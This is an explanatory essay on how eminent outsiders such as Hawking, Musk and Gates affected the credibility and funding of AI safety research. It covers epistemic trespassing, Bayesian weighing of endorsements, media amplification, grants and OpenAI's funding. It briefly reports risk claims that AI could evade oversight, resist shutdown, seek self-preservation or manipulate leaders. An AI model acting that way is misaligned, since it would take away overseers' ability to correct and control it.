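# How outside-field authority has helped and hurt the credibility of AI safety research

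## What is outside-field authority, and who is an outsider to AI safety research?

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) divides it into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Some of the work concerns harms that are already common, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery.

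Since 2014, famous people have lent their names to the larger claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic and might even pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the best-known version, the danger comes from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain and pursues aims that nobody can correct. Specialists have not settled the matter. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio chairs a recurring review of the evidence, and over 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, humans could lose control of AI if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, but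 experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

Most people cannot assess that disagreement themselves, so they defer, meaning they believe something because someone else does, without judging the arguments. Deferring to a pilot or a pharmacist is sensible. Outside-field authority is the weight an audience gives to a person's view on one subject because of their eminence in another, which is a stranger reason to defer. For example, an audience might trust a Nobel laureate in physics more about AI because of the prize, even though the committee assessed only the laureate's work in physics.

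### Trespassing and its critics

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and did not find the effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign.

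Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, possibly much narrower than a university department. An expert in it has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. People who recognise that they lack the evidence or the skill have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they can show that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks trespassers can rarely show any of these. Judging another field worthless usually takes some knowledge of it, and a question that one side's evidence had settled would no longer be debated.

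He turns to psychology on whether skills carry over between fields, and the findings are less bleak for outsiders than his conclusion. In a 1991 study, the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school seniors conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians from other specialties still beat the students. People can also apply a skill where it is useless. When experimenters told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked the captain's age, about three-quarters gave a number. An eminent scientist from a nearby field is therefore probably a better guide than a layperson and a worse one than a specialist, and the advantage over a layperson probably shrinks the further the scientist's field is from the subject.

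Ballantyne calls questions that span several fields hybridized. Explaining the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether people could lose control of advanced AI seems to be another hybridized question. Machine learning bears on how trained systems behave, decision theory on how a capable agent with a given goal would act, and political science on how firms and states would respond. By Ballantyne's standard, anyone who answers confidently from a single discipline is trespassing, whether they are a cosmologist or a machine learning researcher (someone who builds or studies systems that learn from data). He recommends collaborating with people from the other fields, who can test an answer before its author relies on it. He also separates investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it. By that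 distinction, a physicist can more easily justify saying that the risk deserves study than saying that AI will probably end humanity.

In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) argues that this analysis is too limited because it depends on what trespassers recognise about themselves, and many never admit to having crossed a line. He wants an account that covers them too, and one in which the trespasser's expertise is part of what goes wrong. This second requirement fits famous endorsers well. A taxi driver may hold the same view of AI as a famous endorser, on the same thin evidence, and mislead hardly anyone because no newspaper prints it.

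Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient about trespassing. They think outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they require outsiders to know how and to whom to defer. By deferring they mean taking specialists' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously, which is a looser sense of the word than simply adopting a belief. Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. His title suggests an opposite vice, squatting, in which a profession occupies a question it has no special means of answering. That objection is hard to dismiss for AI risk, since nobody agrees on which field the subject belongs to.

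### When an endorsement is evidence

Whether a speaker ought to have spoken is one matter. What a listener should conclude is another, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work it out:

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. An endorser's eminence should change a reader's estimate only through its effect on this ratio. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a well-known physicist then endorses it. The reader thinks this physicist would endorse the claim with probability 30% if it were true and 10% if it were false. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%. If the physicist were equally likely to endorse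 the claim either way, perhaps because signing is easy and the cause is fashionable, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 10%.

If five people of the same quality endorse the claim independently, so that each adds separate evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by 3 five times, or by 243 in total. Odds of 1 to 9 become 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if all five read the same book and would have repeated its conclusion whether or not it was right, the first endorsement raises the reader's probability to 25% and the other four add nothing.

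The general condition comes from Goldman (2001), in *Experts*. Once a first person has endorsed a claim, the value of a second endorsement is this ratio:

P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) ÷ P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

A guru's blind follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time in both cases. To add weight, the second person must be more likely to disagree when the first is wrong. Someone who hears the first person's reasons, thinks of objections the first never considered and finds that they fail meets that condition, even though the idea came second-hand.

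Most real endorsers fall somewhere between the guru's follower and the independent witness. If each of the last four readers of the book would endorse it with probability 60% if its thesis were true and 50% if it were false, each endorsement multiplies the odds that the thesis is true by 1.2. A reader of their open letter then ends up about 41% confident in the thesis, compared with 25% if the four were followers and 96% if they were independent. Refusals are also evidence, though lists of signatories omit them. In the example of the five independent endorsers, each person would decline to sign with probability 70% if the thesis were true and 90% if it were false, so ten refusals would lower the reader's confidence from 96% to about 69%.

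People's opinions can also depend on each other even if the people have never met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who sex chickens by the same rule of thumb. The rule is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. When they all say a chicken is male, an onlooker should be 90% confident that it is, just as if only one of them had said so, because anyone could have predicted that they would agree. Two scientists who come to fear AI through the same analogy may likewise provide no more evidence than one.

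Not everyone accepts that dependent opinions can be worthless. Barnett considers the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that a person who copies a source after checking that it is trustworthy has surely told us something. He replies that the check carries the information, so a listener who already knew about it would learn nothing more from the agreement. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth and says that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic still holds for the pure follower, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. How many real endorsers are pure followers remains an open question.

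This matters most to readers who cannot assess the case themselves. *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates the point with a sprinkler that runs 10% of the time at night. When it is running, the pavement is slippery with probability 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they then learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night adds nothing more. Similarly, an expert's endorsement is a clue to whether good arguments exist, and it becomes less useful as a reader examines the arguments directly. Few readers can examine them perfectly, so the endorsement usually keeps some value.

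### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Quantifying the value of an endorsement requires knowing how competent the endorser is, and the two camps disagree about who is competent. Many machine learning researchers regard the philosophers and physicists who warn about superintelligence as the outsiders, and think that people who have never built AI systems cannot tell plausible failures from imaginary ones. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects statements of this view in order to rebut them. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that proposing specific safeguards against such an ill-defined threat was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said the worry came from confusing real progress in one part of AI with the far harder task of building a machine with a will of its own.

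Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, just as knowing all about cement does not qualify a person to place a building's emergency exits. He adds that AI developers' careers and stock options give them a stake in whether AI is considered dangerous. He also complains that the debate gives a hearing to outsiders such as web developers, psychologists and "professional atheists".

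The cement comparison holds only if someone else knows where the exits belong. Fire engineers can learn from past fires, but Yampolskiy himself grants that the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones, because nobody can yet test them. The point about incentives also applies to safety researchers, whose careers benefit if the danger is real. Goldman distinguishes people who possess a substantial body of truths in a domain from people who merely have a reputation for it, and it is difficult to show that anyone possesses such a body of truths about machines that do not yet exist. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky has accordingly held that no existing field contains the relevant expertise.

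Lay readers also cannot easily judge between rival experts. Goldman offers tests for doing so, such as looking for distorting interests, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that applying these tests is itself close to trespassing. A layperson may notice that one expert has money at stake but lack the knowledge to tell how much it has distorted that expert's judgment.

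In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure how much AI experts know of the safety literature. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI risk, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

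One of the eight terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. A system built to cure a disease and one built to trade shares would both do worse at their tasks if someone switched them off. Among Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and among academics the share was 70%. (In the abstract, 21% is the share who had heard of it, but in the results it is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the safety vocabulary were also more worried. For example, "scalable oversight" means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with that term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

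Field infers that some scepticism may come from not having read the arguments, but his data give this limited support. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of it could come from the handful of safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried. People who are already worried also have more reason to read safety papers. The reading exercise was a more direct test and produced no clear change of mind, although a single short excerpt is little to change someone's mind with, and only 87 respondents got that far. The response rate was about 10%, so respondents may differ from the people who did not answer.

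The survey is better evidence on who is an outsider. In it, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, including many who could not have named the concept, so not knowing a term doesn't mean never having met the idea. And 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% called those risks overstated. Safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about standard machine learning tools, especially the harder ones, so each group had part of the knowledge that a hybridized question requires.

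### Four kinds of messenger

Endorsements of the claim since 2014 provide different evidence depending on who made them. Eminent scientists from other fields, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, have general skill in weighing evidence but usually little direct knowledge of machine learning, and several of them may have taken their view from the same few authors. Funders and technology executives, most prominently Elon Musk, may have seen unreleased systems first-hand. But they have a financial stake in the outcome, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also help advertise it.

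Public figures such as politicians, clergy and entertainers seldom have evidence about how AI systems will behave. Some do have standing to speak about what a society should permit or value once it knows the risks. For example, a bishop speaks with relevant authority about human dignity but is an outsider when giving odds of extinction.

AI researchers who had not worked on safety, such as Geoffrey Hinton before his public warnings, are the hardest to classify as insiders or outsiders. They know how the systems learn but may know little about the arguments over control. Many also had professional reasons to keep quiet. If those reasons deter researchers who find the evidence weak more than those who find it strong, a warning from such a researcher is stronger evidence than the same warning from a celebrity with nothing to lose.

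## What did famous outsiders say about AI from 2014 to 2018, and whom did they reach?

In spring 2014 three physicists and a computer scientist used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine intelligence, to argue that people should take the possibility seriously. The physicists were Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark of MIT and Frank Wilczek, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force. The computer scientist was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook and the only one of the four who worked in AI. *The Huffington Post* published their article on 19 April, and the British newspaper *The Independent* ran it in May under a headline that named Hawking but not his co-authors.

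The four wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that no physical law stops particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain. Such a machine might redesign itself repeatedly, an idea they took from Irving Good, who proposed it in 1965. They warned that the machine could manipulate human leaders or develop weapons that people cannot understand.

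Physicists are well placed to judge the first step, but it shows only that such machines are possible, not when anyone will build them or whether they would escape control. Hawking and Wilczek had no special standing on those questions. The authors offered no date or probability. They asked for more research and complained that little serious work went on outside non-profit institutes, naming four. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty.

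That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine with roughly human abilities could improve itself into a superintelligence, and that an existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a guide for teachers, puts the famous warnings after the book. Elon Musk's did come later, but Hawking and his co-authors had published theirs before it. Bostrom's institute was, however, among the four institutes they named.

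### Musk, Hawking and Gates

On 3 August 2014 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) also quotes a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.) Twitter users shared or favourited the first tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*.

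In October, an audience member at an MIT aerospace conference asked Musk about AI. He replied that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he increasingly favoured some regulation, perhaps at the international level. He then added, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) omitted that this was a guess and described AI as humanity's "biggest existential threat", and other outlets repeated the claim in that form. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had also put $40 million into an AI company called Vicarious. Musk said he invested to keep an eye on the technology.

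Hawking also made his best-known statement about AI in reply to a question, this one about the new system he used to speak. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2 December 2014). He said that such an AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans evolve too slowly to compete. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, a chatbot maker, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

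Days later, for *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), the news agency AFP asked academics about Hawking's warning, and several AI researchers called it overblown. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui said she had been saying the same thing as Hawking for years and was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out. Her remark illustrates outside-field authority, since Hawking had no more training in AI than she did.

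None of these short statements explained why a machine would harm anyone. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another of the four non-profits, gave a reason that December in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that an advanced system probably would not wake up one day and turn malicious. Musk's demon had suggested the kind of malice that Muehlhauser was trying to remove from the argument. The danger Muehlhauser described, called instrumental convergence, was that a system gathering resources for some other goal might wipe out humanity as a side effect. He also said that the argument did not require such systems to arrive soon, and that he and Bostrom expected them later than AI scientists tended to. He cited a survey in which leading AI scientists, ranked by citations, were asked to assume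 that someone builds AI able to do most human jobs. On average, they gave existential catastrophe a probability of 8% and an outcome that was good on balance 40%.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was more restrained. On 28 January 2015 a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*. He expected machines to do many of our jobs first, which could be good if we managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He did not mention extinction, but The Week's *Bill Gates* reported in its headline that he had called AI a threat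 to humans.

A reader could consistently accept Gates's view and reject Musk's, because Gates expected a problem some decades away, whereas Musk guessed that AI was the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Their opinions were connected, since Musk had read Bostrom and Gates cited Musk. Gates's few lines on Reddit are too brief to show whether his endorsement passes Goldman's test for adding weight to Musk's opinion.

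### A mild letter and its headlines

The endorsement backed by the most AI researchers was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute published it on 11 January, between Hawking's interview and Gates's answer. It was a new non-profit whose founders included Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Earlier that month, it had hosted about 70 researchers at a private conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico.

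Its signatories wrote that the potential benefits of AI were huge, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". An attached document listed research topics, including employment, autonomous weapons and keeping control of AI, and one section dealt with superintelligence.

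More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by the day it was published, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of the field's main scientific association. The institute later posted a list of 86 prominent signatories, and nearly all of the first 35 are AI researchers or founders of AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI laboratory, are near the top, while Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th.

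The list is good evidence that leading AI researchers considered safety research worthwhile, but weak evidence that they feared a catastrophe, because someone who thought the danger remote could also sign the letter. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, signed it, and later that month The Week reported that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. The total number of signatures, which eventually passed 11,000, is even weaker evidence of expert opinion, since the public could sign too. The reporter who covered the letter in Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* signed it.

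Many readers met the letter through headlines that were far more alarming than its text. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it put that machine decades away. Live Science ran *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*. Both articles went on to quote the letter's mild sentences, and Gizmodo's reporter told readers that the signatories were not asking for a ban. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) had an accurate headline, but even that report named Hawking, Tallinn and Musk before any of the AI researchers.

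The most detailed complaint about this coverage was Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its writer accused journalists of endlessly quoting Musk and Hawking on a subject in which neither specialized. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the institute's letter, told the magazine that the letter was partly meant to calm the press and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost exclusively on superintelligence.

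The reporters had grounds for the connection, however. The institute existed to reduce existential threats, and Hawking and Musk both sat on its scientific advisory board. Within days Musk promised it $10 million for research grants and talked of scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. Popular Science then added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The modest wording probably helped win over AI researchers who would not have signed a warning of extinction. The famous supporters helped attract reporters, who then wrote about what those supporters feared.

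A second open letter, in July 2015, made the claims even easier to confuse. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* reported the letter and immediately added that all three had recently warned of the dangers AI posed to mankind. But people can want to ban such weapons without expecting anyone to lose control of a superintelligence, and the January signatories had not asked for any ban.

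### How far the warnings travelled

Researchers in Brazil used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to study how the public came to see AI as risky. They relied on the social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988 to explain why public alarm about a hazard can be far out of proportion to the harm it has done. In this framework, information about a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, newspapers, government agencies and circles of friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal by choosing what to repeat and how to describe it. People then react to the version that reaches them, and their reactions have secondary effects, such as lawsuits, higher insurance costs, lost trust and demands for regulation. Some secondary effects are benign, such as the new companies and research institutes that resulted in the case of AI.

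The researchers examined when Twitter users began to associate AI with risk to a significant extent, and which risks they had in mind. Users mostly associated AI with existential risk, and this association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk made his "demon" remark and Hawking gave his BBC interview. The researchers traced it to public statements by experts, whom they considered the real drivers of risk perception up to that time, rather than to any disaster. Automated systems had already failed in public. In May 2010, for example, automated trading contributed to a "flash crash" in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. But Twitter users came to see AI as dangerous more than four years later, when famous people started talking about it.

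That timing is suggestive, but in the same period Bostrom's book was selling, *Transcendence* had been in cinemas and machine learning was improving quickly. Twitter data cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of Hawking's fame. Twitter users are also unrepresentative of the public, and someone who posts about killer robots may be joking. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared ordinary users who tweeted about AI with experts who did, and found that both groups were optimistic about its progress, though the experts were somewhat less so. The warnings may therefore have changed which danger people associated with AI risk, without making most of them pessimistic about AI.

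Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced the statements from the press into government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos uses "expanding experts" to mean prestigious people whose expertise in other fields is undeniable but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos arranged events from 2014 to 2018 in a chronology and argued that these experts had systematically shaped the view of AI as an existential threat and influenced policy documents, while AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The Brazilian researchers credited "experts" with much the same shift in opinion. Both accounts can be right if the speakers were experts in fields other than AI, as Hawking and Musk were.

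Dozens of leading AI researchers signed the January letter, so "absent" is too strong a word for it, though it fits the headlines better. Some AI specialists, like outsiders, also inflated expectations of AI. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK, who said hype could harm their research because people might expect or fear more than the specialists could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funding.

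A chronology can show that officials took up a subject after Hawking spoke about it, but not what they would have written if he had kept quiet. Early drafts, interviews with the officials, or a comparison with a country where the warnings received little coverage would give stronger evidence of his influence.

Officials who noticed the warnings did not necessarily accept them. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which a committee of the National Science and Technology Council considered whether machines might improve themselves into superintelligence. The committee concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy. It reasoned that the government's near-term policies should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended tackling the safety, security and privacy problems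 that AI already posed and investing in research on the longer-term ones. The signatories of the January letter had requested similar research, but the committee did not treat AI as the greatest threat to humanity.

British legislators took up the subject in 2018 in the House of Lords' *AI in the UK*. The committee that wrote it wanted ethics at the centre of AI development and said AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people", according to Rutland's *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI,' as Imperial academics advise House*. That principle applies to weapons and fraud at least as readily as to superintelligence. Bostrom appeared before the committee but did not go into the existential risks, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*. His institute set out its long-term safety concerns in written evidence instead.

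## Did their endorsements bring money and researchers to AI safety?

Musk's $10 million was the first large sum to follow the famous warnings. He promised it in January 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which set aside $6 million for a first round of research grants. Open Philanthropy, a second funder now called Coefficient Giving, described that round in detail in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It thought these were the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

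Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded, and in about May they told the institute to expect at least another $1 million. After attending the expert panel's meeting in late June, they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

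The extra money also let the institute choose one- or two-year projects and still spend all of Musk's donation, which he had required it to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years.

On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in grants, or roughly $190,000 a team for up to three years. It kept Musk's other $4 million for later. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists some of the winners. A project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others dealt with AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of automation and human control of weapons. The winners included the president of the field's main scientific association and one of its past presidents. So although Musk gave the money out of fear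 of superintelligence, it paid for a good deal of research that a sceptic about superintelligence could support.

### What went wrong with the grants

Open Philanthropy was happy with the outcome but noted several problems. Some applicants were unsure what kinds of research were eligible. The institute capped overheads at 15%, and applicants did not know whether to negotiate this with their universities. It also told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, which pushed budgets down and made a long application less worthwhile.

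Between the two rounds, some leading institutions withdrew proposals that Open Philanthropy considered strong. Its staff never learned why, but they suspected the pressure on budgets. They thought the withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is the method behind today's leading AI systems, so the first money the warnings raised did not reach some of the researchers whose methods would matter most.

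The institute's role was also awkward, because it was advising Open Philanthropy on the proposals while asking it for money. It passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but Open Philanthropy's staff found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. The staff concluded that anyone running such a competition should first ask people from the academic field to comment on the process.

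### Who was relying on whom

Musk justified his gift by saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. Kumar reports that seeing the researchers' widespread agreement moved Musk to fund the programme.

Those researchers had signed a letter from an institute that outsiders had helped to found and that Musk advised. Musk gave their signatures as his reason for donating. When the institute announced in July that it was giving the researchers his money, it cited the concerns of Gates, Musk and Hawking as background to the new programme. Anyone who treated the signatures and the donation as separate reasons to worry would have counted the signatures twice.

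The researchers' agreement still mattered, since they were free not to sign. It may have persuaded Musk that respectable scientists would accept money for this work, but it probably did not cause his concern, because he had compared AI to nuclear weapons five months earlier.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

The best-documented case of endorsements moving a funder is Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy and described his experience in its 2016 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 he met people who worried about advanced AI and recommended MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He could follow the basic argument but felt unqualified to judge it. He thought the most important evidence was that MIRI had no impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise. He assumed that such people had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

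In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI in which he guessed at the missing counterargument to its views. MIRI expected advanced AI to be an "agent", acting in the world to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought it could be a "tool", more like a mapping program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. His friends in technical jobs often found this idea intuitive, and he suspected that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they did too.

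He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of seeming unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. In January 2014 he and his colleagues began a brief investigation of the subject.

Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release and thought it made MIRI's case more clearly, but he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. He was surprised when it received a lot of positive attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unpersuasive, and none he saw from AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. He did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's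 arguments, but the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

Karnofsky gave too much weight to AI researchers' silence about MIRI's arguments. Suppose he had thought they would stay silent with probability 90% if they had refuted the arguments, and 30% if they had examined them and found them sound. Their silence would then have tripled the odds that the arguments were bad. But if most researchers had never examined the arguments, they would have been about equally likely to stay silent whether the arguments were good or bad, so their silence would have been almost no evidence. Karnofsky came to believe that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" and that there was therefore no group of experts whose silence he could interpret. He resolved to treat missing endorsements as weaker evidence in future.

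Fame was only part of this. Russell worked in AI himself, and private conversations with AI researchers had already weakened Karnofsky's old view. Publicity may have helped mainly by making the book hard to ignore, so that critics answered it and Karnofsky could read their answers. He still had to judge those answers as a layperson, which was his original difficulty. Researchers who thought the subject silly also might not have replied.

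He also gave reasons unrelated to endorsements. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had become more favourable to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that included many of the people worried about AI. MIRI had also improved its operations.

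Famous supporters could also have discouraged Karnofsky from funding AI safety. Open Philanthropy looked for causes that others neglected, and in early 2015 he wondered whether the letter and Musk's gift meant that AI safety no longer needed help. By 2016 Musk had turned his attention to a new organisation, OpenAI. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that he knew of no other private funder of similar size and announced that the subject would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year.

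In the same essay, he said he thought efforts to publicize the risks had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage. He thought this could lead to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed it might then become hostile to any discussion of risk.

### OpenAI's founding money

Musk's other major gift in this period went to OpenAI, which he, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others announced as a non-profit in December 2015. They wanted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, to benefit all of humanity. Safety was part of the plan from the beginning. TechYes' *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed that he and Musk be the first members of a safety board, which would hold a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous.

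Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that he suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

Musk gave far less than that. He donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, according to a court order published by FindLaw. An earlier ruling in the same dispute put the total at over $44 million (Varona, 2025, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. By OpenAI's figures, the non-profit received around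 $135 million, less than a seventh of the announced billion, and at most about a third of that $135 million came from Musk.

Musk puts his share higher, contending that he supplied about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, along with strategic guidance and credibility, according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*. Both figures can be right, because other donors gave more as his support declined. Altman testified that Musk's suspension of his quarterly donations in 2017 left OpenAI in "a very tough position", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The next year, OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million and raised just under $50 million.

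The lawsuit that made these figures public ended in May 2026. Jurors decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

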